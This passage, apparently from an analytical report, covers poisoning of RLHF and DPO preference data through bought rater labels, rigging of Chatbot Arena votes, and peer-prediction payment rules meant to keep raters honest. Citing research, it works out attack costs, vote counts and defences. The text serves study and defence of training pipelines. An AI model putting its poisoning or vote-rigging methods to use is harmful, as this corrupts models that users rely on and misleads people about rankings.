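A mathematical result makes the same point more precisely. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied a simplified version of DPO and proved a lower limit on the number of labels an attacker has to reverse:

reversed labels ≥ G / (2β)

Here β is a DPO setting, and G measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target. Reversing one label can change that pull by at most 2β, so a bigger change requires more reversals. This limit gives only the minimum number of reversals. The attacker may need many more, or no set of reversals may work.

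G is a sum over the comparisons in the dataset. If the buyer wants to change the verdict on one laptop, only the comparisons relevant to that laptop contribute much to G. Making the model worse at everything would require buying more than 33,000 labels, by the earlier arithmetic, because nearly all 100,000 comparisons count against that change.

This helps to reconcile the experiment on financial news with a proof by Nika and colleagues (2025), cited by Yang and colleagues, that the number of slanted pairs an attacker has to add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Extra honest data raise the price of an attack if they cover the attacker's subject, as they would in a general sample, but add little to it if they cover other subjects.

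The separation is never perfect in a real model. Honest labels that reward balanced product comparisons could also protect the laptop verdict, because the model may apply the same habit to laptops. The figure of 34 labels in the example leaves this out, so it is probably too low for a subject that resembles many others, though it may be about right for an obscure one.

### From a laboratory dataset to a commercial pipeline

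In these experiments, the researchers put corrupt labels directly into the training data instead of bribing raters, but a vendor's labels first pass through gold questions, human review and often a merging rule. The attackers in the experiments also had some control over the prompts. Both differences make a commercial pipeline harder to corrupt than the percentages suggest.

Commercial models also go through more training. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, a round of DPO on honest labels largely removed a backdoor planted in the example answers, and corrupting the reward model afterwards did not restore it. Developers can also use training methods that tolerate some reversed labels, such as the variant in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). Where software can check answers, as it often can in maths and coding, developers can train on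 the results of those checks instead of on preference labels that someone could buy.

Other features of commercial training help the buyer. A developer may run DPO on its newest preference data, as Meta did for Llama 3. If that data contains only ten comparisons about laptops, four bought labels outweigh the honest ones on average, however much older data the developer has. A vendor that supplies both example answers and preference labels could also expose the developer to corruption at two stages, which worked much better in the experiments than corruption at one.

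Larger models may not be safer either. In the RLHF experiments, only the smallest model resisted. That comparison covers only four models, and none of the models in these experiments had more than 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the leading chatbots, which are far larger.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to want votes. The site suits someone buying votes better than paid rating does, because voters choose their own prompts and anyone can look up the result.

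Two teams estimated in 2025 how many votes it would take to change the ranking. Both ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes and did not test attacks on the live site. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that software could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy, so hiding the models' names gave little protection. They then simulated an attacker who voted only when that model appeared.

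| Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to submit far more prompts than votes because the site picks two models at random and the target model is rarely one of them. Models that already had many votes were harder to move.

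*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so a model can rise when the model just above it loses to a third, and an attacker can use every vote. Under ideal conditions, 20,000 such votes, a little over 1% of the total, raised a model about ten places, compared with four for an attacker who voted only in comparisons that included that model. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, the average gain was three to five places.

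Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. Some of Huang and colleagues' figures are similar, but the two teams count votes differently. What Min and colleagues call a vote corresponds to a submitted prompt in the table, so their attack takes far fewer prompts than a comparison of the two headline numbers suggests.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes could move some models two or three places in a public set of just over 100,000 votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. The site's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a similar move there might take up to 100,000 manipulated votes.

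A few votes can also change a ranking when nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a carefully chosen 0.003% of votes can change which models rank highest. In earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, described in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025), adding 10% hostile or low-quality votes moved a model by up to five places.

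Neighbouring models on Chatbot Arena often have almost equal scores, so a tiny change in score can swap their ranks. When a reward model is trained on slightly corrupted labels, however, a tiny change in its scores usually has only a tiny effect on the chatbot. The number of votes needed to change a model's rank on Chatbot Arena is therefore a poor guide to the number of labels needed to change a model in training.

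### Defending the leaderboard

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on an unprotected site would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the software that recognises the chosen model. A site can raise the cost by requiring a login, which makes accounts harder to obtain, and by limiting votes per account, so that an attacker needs more accounts. If the site refused to count repeated prompts, each prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20, and the 206,000 prompts needed to lift a model from fifth to first would cost about $450,000. Refusing repeated prompts would do much less against a developer promoting its own model, who could build in a hidden mark and recognise the model's answer to any prompt.

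Both teams also tested ways to spot dishonest voters. One statistical test, which compares an account's votes with those of ordinary visitors, caught crude attackers but often missed those whose votes partly resembled normal ones. Huang and colleagues found that publishing slightly altered scores helped expose attackers who relied on the public ranking, but also made that ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues tried two further defences. Suspending accounts that gave the same response many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from a simple attack. Discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record worked less well. Even a strict version of this filter left the more efficient attacks with gains of six or seven places, and it would also discard honest votes for an underrated model.

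Huang and colleagues reported the problem to the site's operator in August 2024, and Min and colleagues reported it in September. The operator said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. It already used bot protection, limits on voting and checks for malicious users. It then worked with Huang and colleagues to add further measures, including logins and a test to tell people from bots.

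These measures are meant to catch false votes or false voters, but Fleisig and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need either. Reka Core, a model that did well in Hungarian, rose from 33rd to 18th place when they added comparisons in that language. The added votes were copies of real ones, so each could be an honest verdict on the two answers. The researchers suggest grouping prompts by language or subject and giving each group a fixed weight. Paid raters who can choose their tasks could affect preference data in a similar way by working mostly on subjects where honest opinion already favours the answers they want to promote.

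## Paying raters by comparing their reports

A vendor that pays the same for every label gives raters no financial reason to work carefully. Paying more for honest, careful labels is difficult because few preference labels have a known right answer, so the vendor can usually only compare one rater's report with other people's. Payment rules based on such comparisons are called peer prediction, and since the early 2000s researchers have been looking for one under which honesty earns the most.

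### Why pay for agreement can reward lying

The simplest rule pays each rater $1 whenever an anonymous partner gives the same judgment on the same pair. Suppose a developer always shows its new model's answer first, that answer is better 80% of the time, and raters judge correctly 75% of the time. An honest rater then says "first" on 65% of pairs (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25).

Now suppose a rater reads a pair and thinks the second answer is better. Because the first answer usually wins, there is still a 57% chance that it is better here and the rater has made a mistake. The chance that the partner says "first" is therefore

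0.571 × 0.75 + 0.429 × 0.25 = 0.536

The rater expects to earn 53.6 cents by saying "first" and 46.4 cents by telling the truth. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so paying buyers for agreement would discourage this buyer from complaining.

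The vendor could shuffle the answers so that each is equally likely to come first. A rater who prefers the second answer would then expect the partner to agree 62.5% of the time, so honesty would pay. But shuffling doesn't solve the bigger problem that raters who always say "first" agree every time without reading anything, while honest raters agree only 62.5% of the time. This is an uninformative equilibrium, since a rater who stopped following the pattern while the others continued would no longer match them.

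Theorems about better rules offer guarantees of different strengths. The weakest is that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that a rater earns the most by being honest if everyone else is honest. A rule with this guarantee is incentive-compatible, but raters might still earn more by all switching to some other pattern of reporting. A stronger guarantee is that honesty is the equilibrium that pays raters the most. A third is that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other raters do.

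### Scoring each report as a forecast

Miller and colleagues proposed that the vendor turn each report into a forecast of what another rater will say, then pay according to how good the forecast was. The vendor does the calculation, so raters only have to report their opinion. One suitable formula is

score = ln(probability the forecast gave to the partner's actual report)

In the example, a report of "second" becomes a forecast that the partner will say "first" with probability 0.536, and a report of "first" becomes a forecast of 0.712. A rater who thinks the second answer is better believes the 0.536 forecast, so honest reporting has a higher expected score (−0.69) than lying (−0.76). The vendor can add a constant to make the payments positive and multiply them to compensate for the rater's effort.

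Miller and colleagues proved that honesty is a strict equilibrium under this rule, so a rater whose partner is honest loses money on average by lying. The proof assumes that the vendor knows how often each answer is better and how accurate raters are, and that raters believe the same figures. The vendor could estimate these figures from past ratings, but the estimates might not hold for a new model.

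The rule also leaves the uninformative equilibrium in place. If everyone always says "first", each rater scores −0.34, above the honest average of −0.63. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof about the simplest setting, with two raters, one task and two possible answers. The proof shows that any incentive-compatible rule that asks only for the answer in this setting has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty. Later designs therefore ask raters for more information or compare their reports across several tasks.

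### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each rater for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The score for the answer is

ln(share of raters who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 40% of raters say "second" but the average prediction was 30%, everyone who said "second" scores ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

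The rule works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the running example, a rater who prefers the second answer expects 46% of the others to say "second", while one who prefers the first expects only 29%. Raters with the less common opinion therefore expect it to be more popular than the average prediction. With a very large pool of honest raters, a rater who thinks "second" scores 0.11 on average by saying so and −0.29 by saying "first".

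The vendor doesn't have to know any probabilities in advance, and raters earn the most in the equilibrium where they all report honestly. But as Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, the proof requires the number of raters on each item to grow without limit, whereas NVIDIA collected three to five labels per pair. A later version works with small groups, but it pays the maximum reward for blind agreement. Shnayder and colleagues add that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities, so paying them for predictions is awkward.

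### Subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to make blind agreement worthless while asking raters only for their answers. The vendor pays two raters for agreeing on a shared pair, then subtracts the agreement it would expect if each had answered at random with their usual frequencies:

score = agreement − [f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)]

Agreement is 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they don't. The vendor measures f₁ and f₂, the shares of "first" in each rater's reports, on other tasks the raters don't have in common.

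In the example, honest raters agree on 62.5% of shared pairs. Each says "first" 65% of the time, so the expected agreement between unrelated reports is 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%. Honest raters therefore earn the difference, 0.08 on average. Raters who always say "first" agree on every shared pair but also on every unrelated one, so they earn zero. Raters who flip coins also earn zero on average, even if the coin is biased.

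Honest raters earn more when they are more accurate and less when the outcome is more predictable. If they were right 90% of the time instead of 75%, they would earn 0.20. If the first answer were better 95% of the time, raters with 75% accuracy would earn only 0.02, because the vendor would expect most of their agreement anyway.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium if every rater is right more than half the time and can't identify tasks on which their partners will be worse than usual. If raters also can't tell the tasks apart before doing them, no other equilibrium pays more. In one other equilibrium, raters earn the same by all working hard and then reporting the opposite of what they think, but it is hard to see why they would choose that.

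Everyone answering blindly is still an equilibrium, because a rater who starts working gains nothing if the partner's reports are random. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that a few trusted raters can eliminate this equilibrium. Working becomes worthwhile if there is any chance that the partner is trusted and the vendor makes the payments large enough.

Those payments may have to be very large. Suppose a rater values the effort of judging a pair carefully at 10 cents. When everyone else is honest, the vendor has to multiply the scores by at least $1.25 to cover that effort. But if everyone else answers blindly and the partner is trusted only 5% of the time, a rater who works earns an average score of 0.004, and the multiplier has to exceed $25. At that rate, once everyone was working honestly, the vendor would be paying about $2 a label for 10 cents' worth of effort.

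### More than two possible answers

When raters choose among several grades, as NVIDIA's did with six, rewarding only exact matches can encourage them to merge neighboring grades. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of two people grading essays from one to five, who can agree more often, and earn more, by reporting "one" whenever they think an essay deserves a one or a two. Preference raters could likewise stop distinguishing between "A better" and "A slightly better", and the developer would lose information about how strong each preference was.

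The researchers checked how common this problem is using 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other's work. Rewarding exact matches works only if one student giving a grade makes a second student less likely to give each of the other grades to the same work. This was true of about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with more.

Their correlated agreement rule redefines a match. For each pair of answers i and j, the vendor calculates

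Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same task) − P(i) × P(j)

The two answers count as a match if Δ is positive, meaning they occur together more often than by chance. The vendor pays 1 for a match on a shared task and deducts 1 for a match between reports on unrelated tasks. Neighbouring grades usually count as matches already, so raters gain nothing by merging them. With two possible answers, as in the running example, the rule gives the same average pay as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

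Shnayder and colleagues proved that under this rule no combination of strategies pays more than everyone being honest, and that honesty always pays more than answering without looking. They call this "informed truthfulness". The rule doesn't always achieve "strong truthfulness", which would also require honesty to pay more than every other strategy that uses the rater's opinion, except for relabelling the answers consistently. For example, if "monkey" and "ape" match exactly the same answers, a rater loses nothing by reporting an ape as a monkey.

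The vendor needs to know only whether each Δ is positive. It can learn this by splitting the tasks in half and using the reports on each half to decide what counts as a match on the other. The guarantee then becomes approximate, meaning that with high probability no strategy beats honesty by more than a small margin. In Shnayder and colleagues' bound, the number of tasks needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so six grades would need 27 times as many tasks as two.

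### Making honesty a dominant strategy

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, designed a rule under which honesty maximises a rater's average pay whatever the others do. The vendor gives two raters the same tasks and splits those tasks into two groups. For each group it calculates

D = (both "first") × (both "second") − ("first", "second") × ("second", "first")

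where each term is the number of tasks with that combination of reports. The payment is D for one group multiplied by D for the other. With more than two possible answers, D becomes the determinant of a larger table.

Misreporting shrinks D on average. A rater who changes half of their "second" opinions to "first" halves the expected D in each group, which cuts expected pay to a quarter. A rater who always answers "first" makes D zero. Reversing every answer, however, only changes the sign of D in both groups, so the payment stays the same. The partner's strategy scales D separately, so it can't make a lie that lowers a rater's expected pay raise it instead.

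Kong proved that honesty is a dominant strategy and the best-paid pattern of reporting, and the vendor needs no prior knowledge. Earlier rules that made honesty exactly dominant needed infinitely many tasks. They paid raters for the information their reports gave about a partner's reports, and most measures of that information cannot be estimated without bias from a fixed number of tasks, as *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains. Kong's measure needs only twice as many tasks as there are possible answers, or four for a two-way choice.

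The theorem holds with four tasks, but that is too few to set a sensible wage. In the running example, an honest pair would get nothing about 95% of the time, +1 about 2.8% of the time and −1 about 2.1% of the time, for an average of 0.0064. A vendor would need much larger batches for the payments to reflect the quality of the raters' work.

The dominance result is also less useful against shirking than it sounds. If a partner always says "first", every strategy earns zero, so honesty is no worse than the alternatives, but the rater has no reason to make an effort. Kong's main analysis assumes that forming an opinion takes no effort, and Kong says that no rule can motivate effort if nobody else is making any. Because a flat wage would also leave honesty no worse than lying, the definition in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) adds that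 honesty must strictly beat uninformative reporting when the others are honest.

The table gives the average scores in the running example. Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because the vendor can rescale each rule.

| Rule | Everyone honest | Everyone says "first" | Guarantee for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for agreement | 0.625 | 1 | None in this example |
| Miller and colleagues | −0.63 | −0.34 | An equilibrium |
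| Bayesian truth serum, very large pool | 0.07 | 0 | Best-paid equilibrium |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.08 | 0 | Best-paid equilibrium, tied with everyone reversing |
| Correlated agreement | 0.08 | 0 | An equilibrium that no other pattern outpays |
| Kong, four tasks | 0.0064 | 0 | Dominant strategy, and no pattern pays more |

### Raters who don't simply maximise average pay

These guarantees concern average scores, but a vendor may pay a bonus only to raters who score above a cutoff, or drop those who score below one, and then luck matters a lot. If everyone else is honest, a rater who answers "first" on all 100 labels under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule will outscore an honest colleague about one time in five.

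Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, proposed a stronger requirement. When the others are honest, an honest rater must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score:

P(honest score ≥ t) ≥ P(dishonest score ≥ t), for every t

Honesty is then the best choice for any rater who prefers a higher score, however cautious they are and wherever the vendor sets the cutoff. The researchers found that no existing rule meets this requirement without strong assumptions about how raters' opinions are related.

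Correlated agreement fails because a rater who cheats can avoid the worst scores. In the running example, when two raters share only two tasks, an honest rater gets the lowest score, −1, about 7% of the time. A rater who submits the same report for both tasks always scores zero. If the vendor dismissed anyone with a negative score, a cautious rater would submit the same report every time without reading the answers.

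The peer truth serum, a different rule from Prelec's, fails for the opposite reason. It pays more for agreement on a rare answer, here 2.86 for "second" and 1.54 for "first". An honest rater earns 1.18 on average, compared with 1.00 for someone who always says "second". But the honest rater receives the 2.86 payment on only 16% of pairs, while the rater who always says "second" receives it on 35%. A rater who needs a high score to keep the job might therefore always say "second".

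One repair is to pay raters by lottery. The vendor converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, then pays a fixed prize with that probability. Since there are only two outcomes, the strategy with the highest average score is also the most likely to win. Miller and colleagues had suggested lotteries for raters who dislike risk. But a single draw discards most of the evidence about a rater's work. When raters are paid for agreement over 100 tasks, it makes the score ten times less sensitive to effort relative to its random variation. Zhang and colleagues recover part of the loss by dividing the tasks into groups and holding a lottery for each.

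They also designed enforced agreement, a rule for two-way choices that needs no lottery. The vendor decides in advance how many of each rater's scored reports will be "first". If the target is 50 out of 100 and a rater says "first" 65 times, the vendor randomly changes 15 of those reports for scoring, then pays for agreement. In the running example, an honest rater would match an honest partner on about 56 of the 100 tasks, and a rater who always said "first" would match on 50.

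The researchers proved that this rule meets the stronger requirement when there are two answers and raters' opinions are positively correlated, but the proof doesn't extend to scales with more grades. Plain agreement pay also meets the requirement if the vendor shuffles the two answers and raters have no other clue to the popular choice. Neither result rules out a different equilibrium, because the requirement assumes that the partner is honest. The researchers also simulated 50 raters and 500 tasks, using real labels of chemical compounds to set how often raters agreed. In the simulation, enforced agreement with a bonus for scores above a cutoff produced a given level of effort for less money than the other rules did.

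### When somebody else is also paying

Peer prediction assumes that raters care about their reports only because of the pay. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude a restaurant reviewer who wants to bring the restaurant more customers. For the same reason, the theory does not cover a rater who has taken a bribe.

The payment rule can still make bribery more expensive. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a rater who thinks "second" expects a score of 0.11 for saying so and −0.11 for saying "first", so lying lowers the expected score by about 0.23. If the vendor sets its bonuses so that honest raters average 50 cents a label, lying costs the rater $1.43. The bribed rater in the earlier example wanted at least $3 to cover the risk of dismissal and would now want at least $4.43. The 34 laptop labels would cost the buyer about $150 instead of $100. But if the partner has taken the same bribe,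 both of them earn more by lying.

Kong's rule has another weakness against bribery. The proof assumes that raters use the same strategy on every task, which Kong considers reasonable when tasks arrive in random order. But a rater paid to slant ratings only on laptop questions can recognise those questions in any order, so the theorem doesn't cover targeted bribes, which matter most to a buyer.

### Rules for preference labels and chatbot use

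Most of these rules treat tasks as interchangeable, but preference pairs differ in subject and difficulty. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a rule for the kind of comparisons used in RLHF. It assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people tend to prefer answer A to answer B, they choose A over a third answer, C, at least as often as they choose B over C. Other raters' comparisons with C therefore provide evidence about A and B, even if nobody else judged that pair.

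Each rater has to judge only one pair. Honesty is a strict equilibrium, and it pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy. That comparison does not cover cases where some raters behave differently from the rest, such as a coalition among honest raters. The rule is better suited to datasets that rank several answers to each prompt, like InstructGPT's, than to those with only two.

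Raters who copy a chatbot are a harder problem, because their reports agree for a reason unrelated to human judgement. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted correlated agreement to give no credit for agreement that comes from copying. The vendor has a chatbot answer the same questions and groups the questions by its answer. It then rewards raters when their answers to the same question match, and makes a deduction when their answers to different questions in the same group match. Raters who all submit that chatbot's answers match equally often on the same question and on different ones, so they score about zero. An honest rater still earns something for agreement that the chatbot's answer doesn't explain.

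The researchers tested the idea on two datasets of subjective labels with five types of language model. When the vendor and the cheats used the same model, and after the researchers allowed for the vendor's copy, human answers had more in common with each other than the cheats' answers did. In simulations, the method was more reliable than the alternatives at identifying raters who answered some questions honestly and copied or guessed the rest. It offers less protection against a rater who forms an honest opinion and then decides whether to replace it with the chatbot's. Catching such a rater might require checking many answers against known ones.

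## Why coordinated raters can beat peer prediction

Theorists prove that honesty is an equilibrium by showing that a single rater can't earn more by changing their reports while everyone else stays honest. This proof doesn't cover a coalition, because its members all change their reports at once, including the reports that the vendor compares theirs with.

Some of the rules also come with a proof that no other pattern of reporting pays more than honest reporting, even if everyone switches to it. But those proofs assume that raters learn only which answer in each pair they think is better. Real raters can also all see which answer is longer without doing the task, and they can use length to coordinate.

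### A coalition that picks the longer answer

In the running example, the new model's answer always appears first and is better 80% of the time, and raters judge correctly 75% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement, pays honest raters 0.08 on average.

Suppose all the raters pick the longer answer instead, and the longer answer comes first half the time. They always agree, so their agreement rate is 1. The rule subtracts the rate expected by chance, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so each rater earns 0.5, more than six times the honest average. The subtraction cancels the pay of raters who always say "first", but reports based on length vary from pair to pair, as honest ones do, so the vendor can't distinguish them from honest reports.

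This coalition out-earns honest raters by even more under Kong's rule, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. With four tasks, raters who all pick by length earn 0.25 on average, while honest raters earn 0.0064.

A coalition can profit without including everyone. If length is unrelated to quality, a coalition member and an honest rater agree only as often as chance predicts, so both earn zero when the vendor pairs them. The average scores under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule are:

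| | Honest partner | Partner in the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rater | 0.08 | 0 |
| Coalition member | 0 | 0.5 |

If a share c of the possible partners belongs to the coalition and the vendor draws partners at random, joining pays when

0.5c > 0.08 × (1 − c)

which means c > 0.08 / 0.58, or about 14%. Below that share, a rater earns more by staying honest. Above it, each new member raises the others' pay and lowers that of the remaining honest raters, so the coalition should keep growing. Under Kong's rule, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 2.5%.

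In a pool of 20 raters who share a rare language, three who choose answers by length are enough to make joining them worthwhile for a fourth. Shuffling the two answers helps somewhat, raising honest raters' average score to 0.125 and the threshold at which joining becomes worthwhile to 20% of raters.

These figures leave out the effort of judging carefully. If a rater values that effort at 10 cents and the vendor pays $2.50 times the score, an honest rater earns 20 cents and nets 10 cents. A rater who picks by length avoids that effort, which lowers the threshold from 14% to about 7%.

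It also falls if honest raters tend to prefer longer answers. Suppose longer answers are slightly better on average, so that honest raters choose the longer one 54% of the time. A coalition member paired with an honest rater now earns 0.04 instead of zero, as does the honest rater, and joining pays when

0.5c + 0.04 × (1 − c) > 0.08 × (1 − c) + 0.04c

or c > 8%. If honest raters choose the longer answer 58% of the time, the threshold is zero. A rater can then pick by length without any accomplices and earn as much as an honest colleague, although the longer answer is better only 66% of the time.

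A buyer of influence could exploit the same weakness. If enough raters agreed to favour one brand whenever it appeared, their ratings would match on those pairs, and the vendor could end up paying them for it. The buyer might then pay little or nothing, as with the conditional bribe described earlier.

### Can a better payment rule solve the problem?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that a rule is vulnerable to signals that take little effort to observe if it uses only the raters' reports, works with three or more raters and doesn't require the vendor to know in advance how the raters' opinions are distributed.

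Suppose that in one job, careful judgements follow one statistical pattern and choices by length follow another, and that in a second job the two patterns are reversed. The vendor sees only the reports, so its payment rule has to pay each pattern the same amount in both jobs. If careful judging pays more in the first job, choosing by length pays more in the second. Paying both patterns equally doesn't help, because careful judging takes effort that every rater would prefer to save.

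The theorem shows that every such rule fails on at least one job. A rule could still work well on jobs where the easy features of an answer vary little or raters disagree about them. Length is a bad case because all raters see it the same way.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose checking some labels against a trusted person's judgement and paying a fixed amount for the rest. Each rater's pay then doesn't depend on what the others report, so raters gain nothing by coordinating. They cite an earlier study by two of them and colleagues, in which a grading system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

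The vendor has to check often enough that a careful rater's expected pay covers the effort. Suppose an expert who is always right judges the checked pairs, and the vendor again subtracts chance agreement. A careful rater scores 0.16 on average, while one who picks by length or always says "first" scores zero. If the vendor pays $10 times the score, a careful rater earns an average of $1.60 per check, so checking one label in 16 covers 10 cents of effort per label. If the expert is right only 75% of the time, like the raters, the vendor has to check one label in eight.

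Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that, for all the peer prediction rules they knew of, using peer prediction on the unchecked labels would require the vendor to check at least as many labels as it would without it. Peer prediction rewards raters for staying with the group, so the checks also have to outweigh that reward. If the vendor in the example paid $1.25 times Dasgupta and Ghosh's score on unchecked labels, it would have to check about 29% of labels, instead of 6%, for honesty to pay every rater more than picking by length.

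The comparison counts only checks and ignores the amount the vendor pays in bonuses. It also assumes that someone can supply unbiased judgements, which is harder for preferences than for sums or spelling. But an expert can judge a random sample of pairs that the vendor draws after the raters have submitted their labels. Raters can't identify these pairs in advance by pooling what they have seen, as they often can with gold questions.

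Other theorists have found partial ways around the problem. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a payment scheme in which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. The scheme requires the vendor to know how raters' opinions are distributed, so the swap argument doesn't apply. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market that has raters predict in turn and pays them for improving on earlier predictions. Raters can still all submit the same uninformative prediction, but they earn nothing by doing so.

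Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a compromise that de Alfaro and colleagues suggested in 2015. Trusted judges check a top layer of raters, and the vendor compares each lower layer with the layer above. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the checks at the top are strong enough, but raters have to know which layer they are in.

### How large a coalition can payments resist?

In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) looked for payments that withstand collusion among people reporting on the same item. The reporters are customers who rate a service as good or bad, and the payer knows the relevant probabilities.

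One proposed solution is to stop rewarding unanimity. The design needs at least four raters. With four, the vendor pays a rater when exactly two of the other three agree with them. If everyone blindly gives the same report, nobody earns more than a token amount. Honest raters disagree now and then, so they get paid more often.

What payments can achieve depends on who colludes and whether the colluders can share money:

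| Who colludes | Can they share money? | Best achievable result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all following the same strategy | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium |
| Everyone, following different strategies | No | Other equilibria remain, but none is better for everyone |
| Up to half the raters | No | Usually, honesty is each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do |
| One person who controls all the reports but one | Yes | Honesty is that person's best choice, at a high price |
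| Everyone | Yes | None |

The second row applies only if colluders make their plan before they see the item. If they compare impressions first, for example by discussing a particular pair in a chat channel, each one knows what the others will report. The same report then pays best whatever the rater's own opinion is, so no payment can make honesty strictly better.

Jurca and Faltings estimated the cost of the third row by generating 5,000 random problems with 5 to 25 raters each. In more than 95% of them, some set of payments could resist the largest possible coalition, which was half the raters. Resisting collusion added almost nothing to the cost when fewer than a third of the raters colluded, but the cost rose exponentially above that share. Payments had to be considerably higher if one person owned all the colluding accounts.

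A third is much better than the 14% in the length example, and these payments would also work against a minority that picked by length, provided length was unrelated to quality. But they depend on the vendor knowing how accurate raters are and how many might collude, and a real vendor would have to guess both. The number of labels per pair also matters. With five labels, resisting one colluder costs little, but two colluders already make up 40% of the raters.

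Colluders who can share money can also get around the four-rater rule. Three of them pick the longer answer and the fourth picks the shorter one, so the three get paid. If they take turns dissenting, each gets paid on 75% of pairs. Honest raters who are right 75% of the time would get paid on only about 35%, assuming the vendor shuffles the answers and pays the same for either report.

### Experiments with people

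Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to peer prediction payments. They told Mechanical Turk workers a story about children collecting sweets at Halloween. Each group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give gummy bears the rest of the time. Each child secretly receives one sweet, and a clown pays the children according to what they claim to have received.

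Players saw the payment table and a summary of the others' past claims but couldn't talk to each other. Most games lasted 20 rounds. Players received $1 plus their average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. The researchers tested four peer prediction rules and a flat payment:

| Payment | Players per game | Games | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one other player, with most for "M&M's" | 3 | 103 | 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, about 5% with everyone honest |
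| Matching one other player, with equal pay for either sweet | 3 | 104 | 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, under 4% with everyone honest |
| Comparison with three others, with no equilibrium in which all make the same claim | 4 | 103 | None ended with everyone honest |
| Comparison with three others, with very low pay if all make the same claim | 4 | 103 | None ended with everyone honest |
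| Flat $0.90 a round | 1 | 411 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Players in the first treatment could earn more by coordinating: each would have averaged $0.91 a round if everyone had been honest, but earned $1.50 when everyone claimed M&M's every time. In the second treatment, both sweets paid the same, so players needed some other way to choose one. Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, and many groups settled on claiming them without communicating.

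The third and fourth rules, which use Jurca and Faltings's approach, prevented unanimous claims. Under the fourth rule, fewer than 2% of games ended that way, but the players didn't become honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random guessing, perhaps because they couldn't work out a better one. A rule can therefore remove the reward for collusion without producing honest reports.

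The experiment was unusually favourable to flat pay. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of payment rules, points out that honesty took no effort, since players only had to report a sweet they had already seen. They also had many rounds to learn how to exploit the payments. Unlike the other players, those on flat pay played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. Judging two long chatbot answers takes effort, so flat pay would probably do worse there. But raters may be able to talk to each other, which would make collusion easier than it was for these players.

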